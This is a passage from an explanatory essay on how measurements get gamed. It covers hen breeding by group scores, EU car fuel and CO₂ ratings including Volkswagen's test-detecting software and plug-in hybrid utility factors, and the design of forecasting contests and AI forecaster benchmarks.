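| Individual | Unrelated | −8.1 days | 9.7 days |
| Individual | Half-sisters | 0.0 days | 12.6 days |
| Individual | Full sisters | 8.1 days | 15.5 days |
| Group | Unrelated | 10.5 days | 9.6 days |
| Group | Half-sisters | 17.5 days | 16.1 days |
| Group | Full sisters | 24.1 days | 22.1 days |

Scoring the group gains nothing when the hens are unrelated purebreds. The danger of scoring individuals depends on how much the animals compete. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime in growing rabbits* (Piles, David and colleagues, 2017) reports this for rabbits in cages of eight. When the rabbits could eat as much as they liked, the genetic effects on a rabbit's own growth were almost unrelated to those on its cagemates' growth. When they got only three quarters of that amount, the correlation was about −0.5, so genes for fast growth tended to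 slow the growth of cagemates.

Group scores can also reward free riders. A hen that lays poorly but has excellent cagemates will be bred along with them. This does limited harm if the breeder keeps or rejects whole cages, because a cage with many poor layers will be rejected. But a breeder who chooses the best cages and then the best hen in each again rewards hens that lay at their cagemates' expense. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel note that group selection works best when groups are small, their members are closely related, few animals move between groups, and no survivors from failed groups breed.

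People can free ride deliberately. Suppose nine workers share their team's earnings equally, an hour of work brings in $18, and each worker values an hour of rest at $5. The team would be $13 better off overall if a worker worked the hour, but that worker would get only $2 of the earnings and so would rather rest. A team score removes most of the reward for working, along with the reward for sabotaging colleagues.

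A breeder who scores groups has fewer units to choose from and can't distinguish good hens from bad ones within a cage. If the hens in each cage are half-sisters, the breeder ignores about three quarters of the ordinary genetic variation. Progress will therefore be slower on traits that cagemates hardly affect. Keeping whole families also leads to inbreeding. If a breeder has 900 hens in 100 family cages and keeps the best ten cages, the 90 hens kept as mothers will all be daughters of ten roosters. According to Purdue University, inbreeding limited Muir's original method to a few generations.

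Breeders can avoid much of this loss by judging each bird on its own score plus a fifth of its cagemates' scores, which lets them choose individuals from more families. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel calculated that this method would give nearly the full benefit of group selection if the cagemates were at least half-siblings.

### Estimating each animal's effect on others

Scoring individuals by their estimated total effects is better in theory, because a good hen doesn't lose out for having bad companions and the breeder can choose from many families. *Presentation of "Incorporation of Competitive Effects in Forest Tree or Animal Breeding Programs"* (Flutre, 2023) describes simulations in which Muir compared four methods on 512 animals in groups of 16. Scoring individuals by total effect always came first, and scoring groups of full siblings came second. Scoring individuals by direct effect alone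 did harm when social effects varied a lot.

With live quail, however, scoring by total effect in mixed cages produced less than half the gain of the conventional score in family cages. Muir, Cheng and Croney think errors in the estimates of genetic variation were the most likely cause. Selection also changes that variation, so the estimates go out of date.

The estimates also require data from about 250 to 500 groups, ideally with two families in each, according to Ellen and colleagues. If every cage holds a single family of equally related birds, a breeder can't separate direct effects from social ones, although the family's total score is still useful. The breeder also has to know which hen laid each egg, which is difficult in a shared cage without trap nests that hold a hen until someone records her egg.

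Neither method requires anyone to watch for pecking, which saves a great deal of labour. Both also capture differences in how likely hens are to die from being pecked, which selecting only against the birds that peck would ignore.

### What breeders do today

Egg companies combine the two approaches. WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* describes how Hy-Line and Institut de Sélection Animale, two major breeding companies, test roosters through their daughters. The pedigree birds that the companies breed from live in individual cages with filtered air, but the daughters live on contract farms in groups of 5 to 12 hens that all have the same father. A rooster therefore gets credit for how well his daughters do together, even though the companies choose individual animals. Ellen and colleagues point out that these tests capture social effects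 without estimating them separately.

Hy-Line's *Farm Trials Play a Vital Role in Genetic Progress* describes tests of related family groups on commercial farms with several kinds of housing. According to Wageningen University & Research's *Breeding against feather pecking*, some companies also use statistical models that identify peckers and victims, and report losing fewer birds since adopting these models.

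Progress under commercial conditions has been slower than in Muir's experiment. Ellen and colleagues describe six generations of selection within a breeding company, which chose birds by how long their relatives survived in family cages. In the three generations that could be compared, hens bred for long survival lived 26 to 29 days longer than hens bred for short survival. The hens bred for long survival outlived the control hens by 13 days in one generation and 19 days in another, but lived 12 days less than the controls in the generation between. Selection was weak because the company had to choose parents before most of the survival data came in.

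Commercial hens are usually crosses between lines. In an early test that Muir, Cheng and Croney mention, the offspring of Muir's line and a commercial line were closer to the commercial birds in aggression and mortality. Breeders may therefore need to select both parent lines for their social effects, or judge them by the performance of their crossbred daughters.

*Comparison of linear mixed models for genetic feather score analysis* (2025) reports that feather pecking has increased in the European Union since its 2012 restrictions on cages. Both methods are harder to use in larger flocks, where breeders can't easily keep families apart or tell which birds affect each other. Sensors that track individual animals may help, and *Towards genetic improvement of social behaviours in livestock using large-scale sensor data* (2023) uses simulated data to study how breeders could use them.

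## Car emission tests

European regulators long measured cars' fuel consumption in a laboratory, under conditions that were unlike those on the road and that every carmaker knew in advance. The result went on the showroom label. Because burning a litre of fuel releases a fixed amount of carbon dioxide (CO₂), the same test also determined each car's official CO₂ emissions. The EU has since revised this metric several times, with mixed results.

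### A test that everyone knew in advance

In the old test, the New European Driving Cycle, a professional driver took a car through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on a treadmill. Carmakers paid the laboratories and could prepare the car. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes how carmakers removed optional equipment to save weight, taped over the seams, took off side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune the engine to the test's exact speeds.

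For about a decade, the CO₂ rating was mainly information for buyers. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average official emissions of the cars each maker sells, and began enforcing it in 2012. If makers had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands also began taxing cars according to their ratings.

Reynaert and Sallee checked the ratings against records from a Dutch fuel-card company. Drivers swiped a card at the pump and typed in their odometer reading, so the records showed how much fuel each car burned between fill-ups. The final sample had 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers. The gap is the percentage by which road consumption exceeds the rating, so a car rated at 4 litres per 100 km that burns 5 has a gap of 25 percent.

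The average gap between cars' rated fuel consumption and their consumption on the road grew from about 12 percent for the oldest models to almost 55 percent for those released in 2014. Ratings fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km in 2006 to less than 4, while road consumption fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9. About 65 percent of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

Heavier traffic or faster driving can't easily explain the growing gap, because the researchers could compare cars of different model years driven in the same months, under the same conditions. After adjustments, the gap for 2014 models was still 34 to 46 percentage points larger than for the oldest ones. It grew at all ten makers they compared, which is consistent with a rule that gave them all the same reason to lower their ratings.

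The size of the gap is less certain than its growth, because most of these drivers had company cars and their employers paid for the fuel. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) uses consumption logs that German drivers, mostly private owners, kept on a website. In those logs, the gap rose from 4 percent for cars registered in 2001 to a peak of about 37 percent in 2016.

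### Who gained from the false ratings

Car buyers paid for more fuel than the label promised, but Reynaert and Sallee found that buyers could still benefit overall, because complying honestly would have made cars more expensive.

In a simulation of the Dutch car market, a rule made each firm cut its average emissions by 5 percent. Honest firms complied by changing their prices to steer buyers towards efficient cars, which raised the median price by €1,860. If firms faked the cut instead, they could avoid most of these price changes. Buyers then gained about €232 per household from better prices and lost about €17 by choosing the wrong car, for a net gain of €215, even though the simulation assumed they fully believed the false ratings. Without the rule, the same faking cost buyers €24, because firms could charge more for cars that looked economical.

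The result depends on honest compliance being a bad deal for buyers. When the researchers assumed that fuel-saving technology was as cheap as the EU's engineering estimates suggested, gaming left buyers €375 worse off, because they missed out on technology that would have saved them more on fuel than it added to the car's price.

Gaming the tests harms the climate. In the main simulation, it raised average fuel consumption to about 6 percent above the level under honest compliance, and people bought more cars. A firm's profits rose by 38 percent if it was the only one gaming and fell by 16 percent if it was the only one staying honest. So once some makers had started taping up their test cars, the others had a strong reason to join them.

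Reynaert and Sallee point out that gaming a rating does not reduce a fuel tax. Drivers pay the tax on every litre they burn, so taping over the seams of a test car does not lower the amount they owe.

### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen went further than taping the seams of one car for a day of testing and changed the cars it sold. In September 2015, American regulators accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test, from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by driving cars with measuring equipment on board.

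Every car carried the software, so testing a randomly chosen showroom car in a laboratory wouldn't have exposed the cheating.

American regulators quickly forced the affected cars off the market. Reynaert and Sallee doubt that regulators could have done this if most new cars had broken the rules. They also suspect that European carmakers felt safe gaming their fuel ratings because their competitors did it too.

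### Four repairs

In 2017, the EU began replacing its old laboratory test with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has a longer and faster driving cycle. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631 on the evolution* (2024) puts the gap between real-world and rated emissions under the old test at about 40 percent by 2017. The Commission expected the new test to raise a typical car's rating by 21 percent, which would leave a gap of 1.40/1.21 − 1, or about 16 percent.

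Cars must also pass tests on public roads at temperatures from −7 to 38 °C, with portable equipment measuring the exhaust. These tests cover harmful pollutants but don't set a CO₂ limit for individual cars, since the EU regulates CO₂ through each maker's average.

The third repair is to test cars already in use, because a manufacturer can't tape up a customer's car. National authorities have to check that the official CO₂ values hold for these cars.

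Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a meter that records all the fuel they burn and the distance they travel. Makers collect the readings wirelessly or when a car comes in for service, and national authorities have collected them at roadworthiness inspections since 2023, unless the owner objects.

In the first official results, for cars registered in 2021, the gap was 23.7 percent for petrol cars and 18.1 percent for diesel. These figures covered only 7 percent of new cars, mostly from a few makers and heavier than average. Díaz and colleagues had readings for about 42 percent of the 2021 cars and weighted them to match the whole market, which lowered the estimated gap to about 18 percent for both fuels. For cars registered in 2023, they estimated a gap of 19.4 percent for petrol and 18.5 percent for diesel, though from a smaller share of that year's cars.

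In the Commission's first results, the gap between petrol cars' real-world and rated emissions ranged from 10 percent at one maker to 32 percent at another. If the gap were the same for every car, buyers could still use the ratings to compare them. With uneven gaps, a car rated at 120 grams of CO₂ per kilometre that exceeds its rating by 30 percent emits 156 grams, while one rated at 130 that exceeds it by 10 percent emits 143, so a buyer who trusted the label would pick the dirtier car.

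Official emissions from new cars with combustion engines, including hybrids, were 16 percent lower in 2023 than in 2018. Díaz and colleagues estimate that these cars' emissions on the road fell by just 1 percent.

### Plug-in hybrids

Much of the remaining trouble comes from plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from a socket. A laboratory can measure what such a car emits in each mode, but not how often its owner will plug it in. The rating therefore assumes a share of electric driving, called the utility factor. If a car emits E grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery, and the assumed electric share is u, its rating is

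(1 − u) × E.

A car that emits 160 grams when running on its engine is rated at 26 grams if u, the assumed share of distance driven electrically, is 84 percent. If the owner drives only 27 percent of the distance electrically, the car averages 117 grams.

Those two shares are realistic. The campaign group T&E analysed meter data and found that cars registered from 2021 to 2023 had an electric share of 27 percent, whereas the rules had assumed 84 percent. The discrepancy has grown since. The table combines the Commission's first results with later figures from T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*.

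| Year of registration | Official CO₂ (g/km) | CO₂ on the road (g/km) | Road figure divided by official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 | 139 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 28 | 138 | 4.9 |
| 2024 | 24 | 145 | 6.0 |

The plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted only 14 percent less on the road than cars with ordinary engines.

Official figures fell by 40 percent in three years while road emissions barely moved. The formula for the utility factor helps explain this. It converts a car's electric range r into an assumed share:

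u = 1 − exp(−P(r/d)).

Here P is a fixed polynomial that begins 26.25x − 38.94x², and d is a distance set by regulators. A car with a longer range gets a higher assumed electric share, whether or not its owner charges it. The average range of new plug-in hybrids rose by about 10 km in 2024, to 78 km. With d at its original value of 800 km, that raises the assumed electric share from 83 to 86 percent. The assumed engine share falls from 17 to 14 percent, which lowers the rating by about a sixth. Official emissions fell by 15 percent in 2024.

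T&E also reports that plug-in hybrids emit 68 grams per kilometre even in electric mode, because their electric motors are too weak and the engine has to help. In the example, this adds another 18 grams and brings the road figure to 135. Carrying both a battery and an engine also makes the cars heavy, so they burn more fuel when nobody charges them.

### The 2025 and 2027 corrections

The EU decided to correct the formula by increasing d in two steps. The values appear in *Automotive Omnibus Proposed Amendments* (2026), a set of requests from ACEA, the European carmakers' association. The next table applies these values to the example car, which has an electric range of 70 km and road emissions of 135 grams.

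| Rules | d | Assumed electric share | Rating (g/km) | Road figure divided by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 800 km | 84% | 26 | 5.3 |
| From 2025 | 2,200 km | 54% | 74 | 1.8 |
| Planned for 2027 | 4,260 km | 34% | 106 | 1.3 |

The second correction, due to start on 29 November 2026, may be delayed. On 28 November, the Commission proposed keeping the 2025 values until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* (Potter, 2026) reports that the proposal still has to go through the EU's adoption process. Earlier that month, three committees of the European Parliament backed a similar freeze for plug-in hybrids made in the EU, followed by yearly updates based on road data, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*.

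Carmakers and their suppliers had lobbied for this in a letter to the Commission's president, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (Källenius and Zink, 2026). They argue that newer models go further on a charge and that a sudden change would devalue investments worth billions and threaten jobs. They also say that how much drivers use electric power depends on charging conditions. The electric share ranges from about 15 percent in Romania to almost 50 percent in Scandinavia, where chargers are more common and charging is cheaper, so they want governments to improve charging instead of penalising the technology. ACEA adds that methods for using the meter data are still immature.

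In *How tighter PHEV utility factor requirements will harm the auto industry*, the engine maker Horse Powertrain argues that 2025 models have stronger electric motors and use the engine less often. It also warns that carmakers would have to raise electric ranges to around 160 km, with larger and more expensive batteries, to stay below the 50-gram threshold for low-emission cars.

The investment argument is the best of these. Makers planned cars around the old rules, and if regulators change a metric at short notice, companies will be less willing to invest in scoring well on the next one. But that is a reason to phase in the change or relax the emission target for a while, which regulators can do without allowing a false rating.

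The claim that newer cars do better is weaker. The 2024 cars emitted 5 percent more on the road than the 2023 cars, even though their electric ranges were longer. The 2025 models may do better, which the meter data will show. The regional figures don't support a freeze either. With d at 2,200 km, the formula gives an electric share of 58 percent for a car with the average 2024 range, which is higher than even Scandinavian drivers achieve.

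### How far a maker should answer for its drivers

The EU uses the ratings to judge whether emissions are falling, so the electric share of driving needs to be right even though carmakers can't make their customers plug in. It is less clear whether each carmaker's score should depend on what its own customers do.

Suppose regulators scored makers directly from the meters. The example car emits 160 grams on its engine and 68 in electric mode, so it would score 146 grams at Romania's electric share of 15 percent and 114 at Scandinavia's 50 percent. The 32-gram difference does not reflect how well the maker built the car. Averaging over thousands of cars would remove random variation between drivers, but not this difference between countries. A maker could therefore improve its score by selling fewer plug-in hybrids in Romania. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), a study of 7.7 million cars,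 found that the electric share is the main reason plug-in hybrids differ in road emissions.

Makers do control some of what the meters record, because they decide how powerful the electric motor is and how quickly the battery charges. In the example, a motor strong enough to keep the engine off in electric mode would save 18 grams per kilometre at an electric share of 27 percent. Results also vary widely between makers. At Mercedes, the largest seller of plug-in hybrids, the gap rose from 329 percent in 2021 to 614 percent in 2023, according to New Energy World. Some of that may reflect who buys a Mercedes, since drivers of company cars with free fuel, for example, have little reason to charge.

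A single assumed share of electric driving gives makers no reason to get their customers to charge their cars more often, while a separate share for each maker creates that incentive but also exposes makers to the risk of bad charging networks. Schools face the same choice between a distorted measure and a noisy one when they choose between tests and portfolios. A reasonable compromise would be to set the assumed share from road data for each country, and then score each maker on how its cars compare with similar cars in the same country. Makers would still be accountable for weak motors and slow charging, but not for a shortage of chargers in a country such as Romania. High enough fuel taxes would also give drivers who pay for their own fuel a reason to plug in.

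For ordinary cars, whose emissions depend less on the driver, Díaz and colleagues support a simpler correction that tightens a maker's target in proportion to any growth in the gap between its road emissions and its rating. Suppose a maker has a target of 100 grams, a rating of 100 and road emissions of 120, then finds a trick that lowers the rating to 95 without changing the car. Its gap grows from 20 to 26 percent, so its target falls to 100 × 1.20/1.26, or about 95, and the trick gains it nothing. But the correction doesn't cover the gap that existed at the start, so a maker that was already gaming the test keeps its advantage.

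### Tests that makers can't predict

Regulators can also make gaming harder by keeping the test conditions unpredictable. Suppose it costs a carmaker €10 million to clean up a model and €2 million to tune it to pass under one set of conditions. Tuning is cheaper if the carmaker knows the conditions in advance. But if the regulator picks one of eight sets at random on the day of the test, tuning for all eight costs €16 million, so it is cheaper to clean up the model.

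The maker could still gamble. If it tunes the car for k of the eight sets and pays a penalty of F million euros when it fails, its expected cost in millions is

2k + (1 − k/8) × F.

If the penalty F is above €16 million, the cheapest way to cheat is to tune for all eight sets, which costs €16 million. If F is below that, cheating is cheapest with no tuning, and the manufacturer pays the penalty. Cleaning up is therefore the cheapest option only if the penalty is at least €10 million, or at least €200 million if the authority tests only one model in twenty. Random tests save the regulator money only if the penalties are large enough to make up for the tests it doesn't run.

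Unpredictable test conditions don't help if the car's software can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software only had to detect that the car was in a laboratory, not predict which test would be run. A drive on an ordinary road is much harder to distinguish from normal use.

The regulator could keep the test conditions secret, or publish the full range and choose from it at random. Secrecy is less fair because somebody always knows the conditions and could leak them to some carmakers, and under the old European system the laboratories depended on carmakers for their income. With a published range, every carmaker knows which conditions are possible, and a car that does well across the whole range is close to what the regulator wanted.

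Random tests still involve luck, because the same car burns more fuel on a cold day in the hills than on a mild day on flat roads. If conditions can move a result by 10 percent either way, an authority that never wants to fail a compliant car has to tolerate results up to 10 percent over the limit, and a car whose true emissions are 5 percent over will usually pass. Luck distorts a ranking more, because it can hide small differences between cars. It therefore makes sense that Europe uses varied road tests to decide whether a car passes and a fixed laboratory test to produce the figure on the label.

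Unpredictability is also expensive for honest firms, which must plan for tests that may never happen. ACEA wants to delete a rule that lets an authority request tests listed as optional, partly to make costs easier to predict. It also wants to remove CO₂ and fuel meters from one set of in-service checks because, it argues, a separate scheme already covers them. Avoiding duplicate tests is sensible, but makers can prepare more easily for tests they can foresee.

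Fuel meters avoid much of this problem because they record every trip, so the software has no special test to detect. But makers build the meters and collect many of the readings, and the more these readings count, the more a maker stands to gain from a meter that reads slightly low. Makers must prove that the meters are accurate before a model goes on sale and in regular production checks. Regulators could also compare the readings with fuel-card records like those Reynaert and Sallee used, since a fuel company bills for every litre it sells.

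## Forecasting contests

An evaluator can check a forecast against events, but one event can't show whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives rain a 70 percent chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been as good as anyone could make. The evaluator needs a scoring rule under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

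*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces such scoring rules to meteorologists in the 1950s. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports r. The penalty will be (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a penalty of

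p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (r − p)² is zero only when r equals p, so the best report is the honest one. The table shows this for a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7.

| Report | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
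| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. A penalty equal to the squared difference between report and outcome is proper, and the squaring is essential to that. If the penalty were the absolute difference, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports probability r would expect a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4r, and would do best by claiming to be certain that the event will happen.

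Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, but the rule may not pay them enough to become well informed. Suppose an evaluator pays $100 minus $100 times the penalty. A forecaster who knows nothing about a question reports 0.5 and gets $75. A day's research would move the forecaster's belief to either 0.3 or 0.7, raising the expected payment to $79. A forecaster who values a day at more than $4 will skip the research and honestly report 0.5. Multiplying all the payments by 100 would make the research worth $400 and preserve the incentive to report honestly, but it would be expensive.

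The Brier score also gives some questions more influence than others. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages about 0.125. Another who knows only the 5 percent base rate for the rare events, but cuts the penalty on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. An evaluator who mainly wants warnings of rare disasters should score those questions separately.

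Mistakes in the answer key matter too, because forecasters score best by predicting the recorded answers. If 5 percent of answers are wrong, an event with a 1 percent chance will be recorded as having happened about 6 percent of the time, so the best forecast becomes 6 percent. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5 percent for one automated method of settling questions.

### When only the winner gets paid

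Most real contests don't pay everyone by score. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that gave its top 2 percent the title of superforecaster. A single big prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to hand out. But forecasters then want the best chance of coming first, which can mean reporting probabilities that differ from what they believe.

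Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70 percent chance and knows her only rival will report 0.75. If she reports 0.70, she is closer to the outcome only if the event doesn't happen, so she wins 30 percent of the time. If she reports 0.76, she wins whenever the event happens, which is 70 percent of the time. The exaggeration adds only 0.0036 to her expected penalty but more than doubles her chance of winning. A rival who expects this will want to report 0.77.

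Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results, explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. This strategy distorts forecasts and diverts effort from predicting the games to predicting the other contestants.

Contests can also reward small distortions rather than extreme forecasts. Suppose three people forecast a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest wins. If all three report the honest average, 0.5, each has a one in three chance. If one reports 0.49 while the other two stay at 0.5, that person wins almost half the time.

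Adding questions makes exaggeration riskier, but only if the questions are independent. Paleka and colleagues show this with a hidden coin that decides whether every question in a contest has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of a yes. The honest forecast for each question is 1/2, with a penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who gambles on heads by always reporting 2/3 averages a penalty of 0.22 if the coin lands heads and 0.33 if it lands tails. Gambling is worse on average, at 0.28, but beats the honest forecast half the time. If some contestants gamble on heads and others on tails, an honest forecaster will almost never win a long contest.

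A single election can decide the answers to many forecasting questions. In September 2024, for example, many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidency. A contestant who answered them as if one candidate were certain to win could, with luck, finish first. This can also happen unintentionally. When an evaluator compares many AI systems with different biases, the top scorer may be the one that was overconfident in the right direction. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different start dates, so that one election can't decide the results of them all.

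### Picking the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize can always make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. A forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, but such a contest has only finitely many possible results, so some different reports must lead to the same results. An honest forecaster therefore won't always do better than a slightly dishonest one.

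Their solution is to give better forecasters a better chance in a lottery. With n forecasters and one event, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − the average R of the others),

where R is 1 minus the Brier penalty. These chances always add up to 1. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so the only way to improve the odds is to raise the expected value of R, which honesty does. This works even if the forecaster thinks the others know more.

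Dividing each forecaster's R by the total would give forecasters a reason to shift their forecasts towards the less likely outcome, because the total depends on whether the event happens.

The lottery removes the reason to exaggerate in the earlier example, in which the forecaster believes 0.70 and the rival reports 0.75:

| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
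|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 48.6% | 53.6% | 50.1% |
| 0.76 | 50.2% | 49.2% | 49.9% |

Honest forecasting is now the best strategy, but only by a small margin, and the winner is chosen almost at random. The mechanism guarantees the most accurate forecaster a better chance of winning than anyone else. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no mechanism that keeps forecasters honest can do better. But with n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 has at most a 2 percent chance of the prize.

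One proposal for contests with many events is to run a separate lottery on each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%.

Awarding each question by lottery can be a slow way to identify the best forecaster. Suppose one of two forecasters has an average penalty 0.05 lower than the other's, a substantial lead. She wins each lottery 52.5 percent of the time, so she wins the contest about 69 percent of the time after 100 questions and 94 percent after 1,000. In a field of ten, against nine rivals equal to one another, even 1,000 lotteries would give her only about a 65 percent chance of finishing ahead of any particular rival. Adding up the scores would be much faster if everyone stayed honest. In the two-person contest, if the gap between the scores varied from question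 to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, the totals would identify the better forecaster about 99 percent of the time after 100 questions.

The guarantee of honesty also requires that news about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. This condition fails in the hidden-coin contest and in an election year. Organisers with few questions or many contestants may do better to split the prize money. The forecasting site Metaculus divided a $5,000 prize among the human entrants in its summer 2026 cup in proportion to their points, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Dividing by the total creates some distortion, as it would in the lottery, but the distortion is small in a long contest because one outcome barely changes the total.

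### Answers that leak into the test

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often test AI forecasters on past events, a method called backtesting. They choose events that happened after a model's training data ends and let the model search only web pages from before the events. Backtesting works only if the answers stay hidden from the model.

When models are tested on old forecasting questions, the choice of question sometimes reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a researcher in 2025 using a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have an answer by 2025 only if she had died. A model can therefore infer the answer from the date of the test, without forecasting. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published set and at least 10 percent in another had similar flaws.

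Questions that researchers write afterwards from news stories can be even worse, because news stories mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one such set without giving it any news, and it chose the right answer out of four up to 80 percent of the time.

Searches limited to pages from before a given date also leak later information, because web pages change while keeping their original dates and today's search engines rank old pages using what has happened since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

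Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, measured how much this matters. In September 2026 they began recording what four commercial search services returned for open questions on two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi. After the answers were known, they repeated some of the searches for 60 of the questions, restricting results to older pages where the service had a filter for this. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from the results, and another language model judged whether the results gave away the answer.

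| Search results | Questions with the answer all but given away | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded live | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, searched later with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper, searched later with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Exa, searched later with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10 percent for the live results comes mostly from facts that were already public and from false alarms. With Exa's filtered results, the model appeared far more accurate than the betting market, whose prices scored 0.176 across the full set of questions. A developer who trusted the filter would have mistaken the model for an excellent forecaster.

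### Whether AI forecasters beat the market

A prediction market is a demanding benchmark because its prices reflect the bets of people who think they know better than the market. They trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents is roughly a forecast of 60 percent.

Tao and colleagues scored five AI models on the 144 questions that had settled, giving them only the evidence recorded live and hiding the market's prices. The models' final forecasts scored between 0.208 and 0.244, where lower is better, so none beat the market's 0.176. Without any search results they scored between 0.258 and 0.300, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent.

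The models nearly matched the market on standard sports bets, and most of their shortfall came from other subjects, such as album sales and awards. Where they trailed badly, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading it did. Changing the search service moved one model's score by up to 0.043, while the four models in the main comparison differed by only 0.027. A contest in which each system does its own searching may therefore measure the search service as much as the model.

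*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger backtest, which used 1,568 Polymarket events and a fixed archive of 18.8 million dated news articles. Search tools improved the scores of all 12 models tested, but every model still trailed the market.

Specialised systems do better than general models equipped with simple tools. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. FutureSearch, the company behind the fifth-placed system, had also grown a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio by 6 percent since June by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, puts general models only about six months behind the specialised ones.

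In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the benchmark compares people and machines on different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. A superforecaster cited in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. The Metaculus Cup is better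 evidence on the first point because people and AIs competed in the same contest. Its result is also harder to attribute to luck, because three AIs finished in the top five rather than one.

### Copying the market price

A forecaster who knows nothing can score well on market questions by repeating the market price. ForecastBench gives entrants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the price on the due date. After adjustment for the number of comparisons, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

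ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the price. On its 100-point index, where always answering 50 percent scores 50, these models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, slightly better than the models did with it. Most of their apparent forecasting skill came from the price.

The remedy is to score forecasters on how much they improve on the market. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) subtracts the forecaster's Brier penalty from the market's. If the market says 0.60, the forecaster says 0.80 and the event happens, the forecaster earns 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. A forecaster who repeats the market price earns zero. Forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, because they can't change the market's penalty. The rule also removes much of the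 advantage of choosing easy questions, since the market does well on those too.

Evaluators have to compare forecasts with the latest market price available before the deadline. On ForecastBench, the due-date price scored 0.077 and the price that entrants saw scored 0.084, where lower is better. If the evaluator used the older price as the benchmark, anyone who looked up the newer one would seem to have real insight. To stop entrants from copying each other, Foresight Arena has them submit a cryptographic fingerprint of their forecasts before the deadline and reveal the forecasts afterwards.

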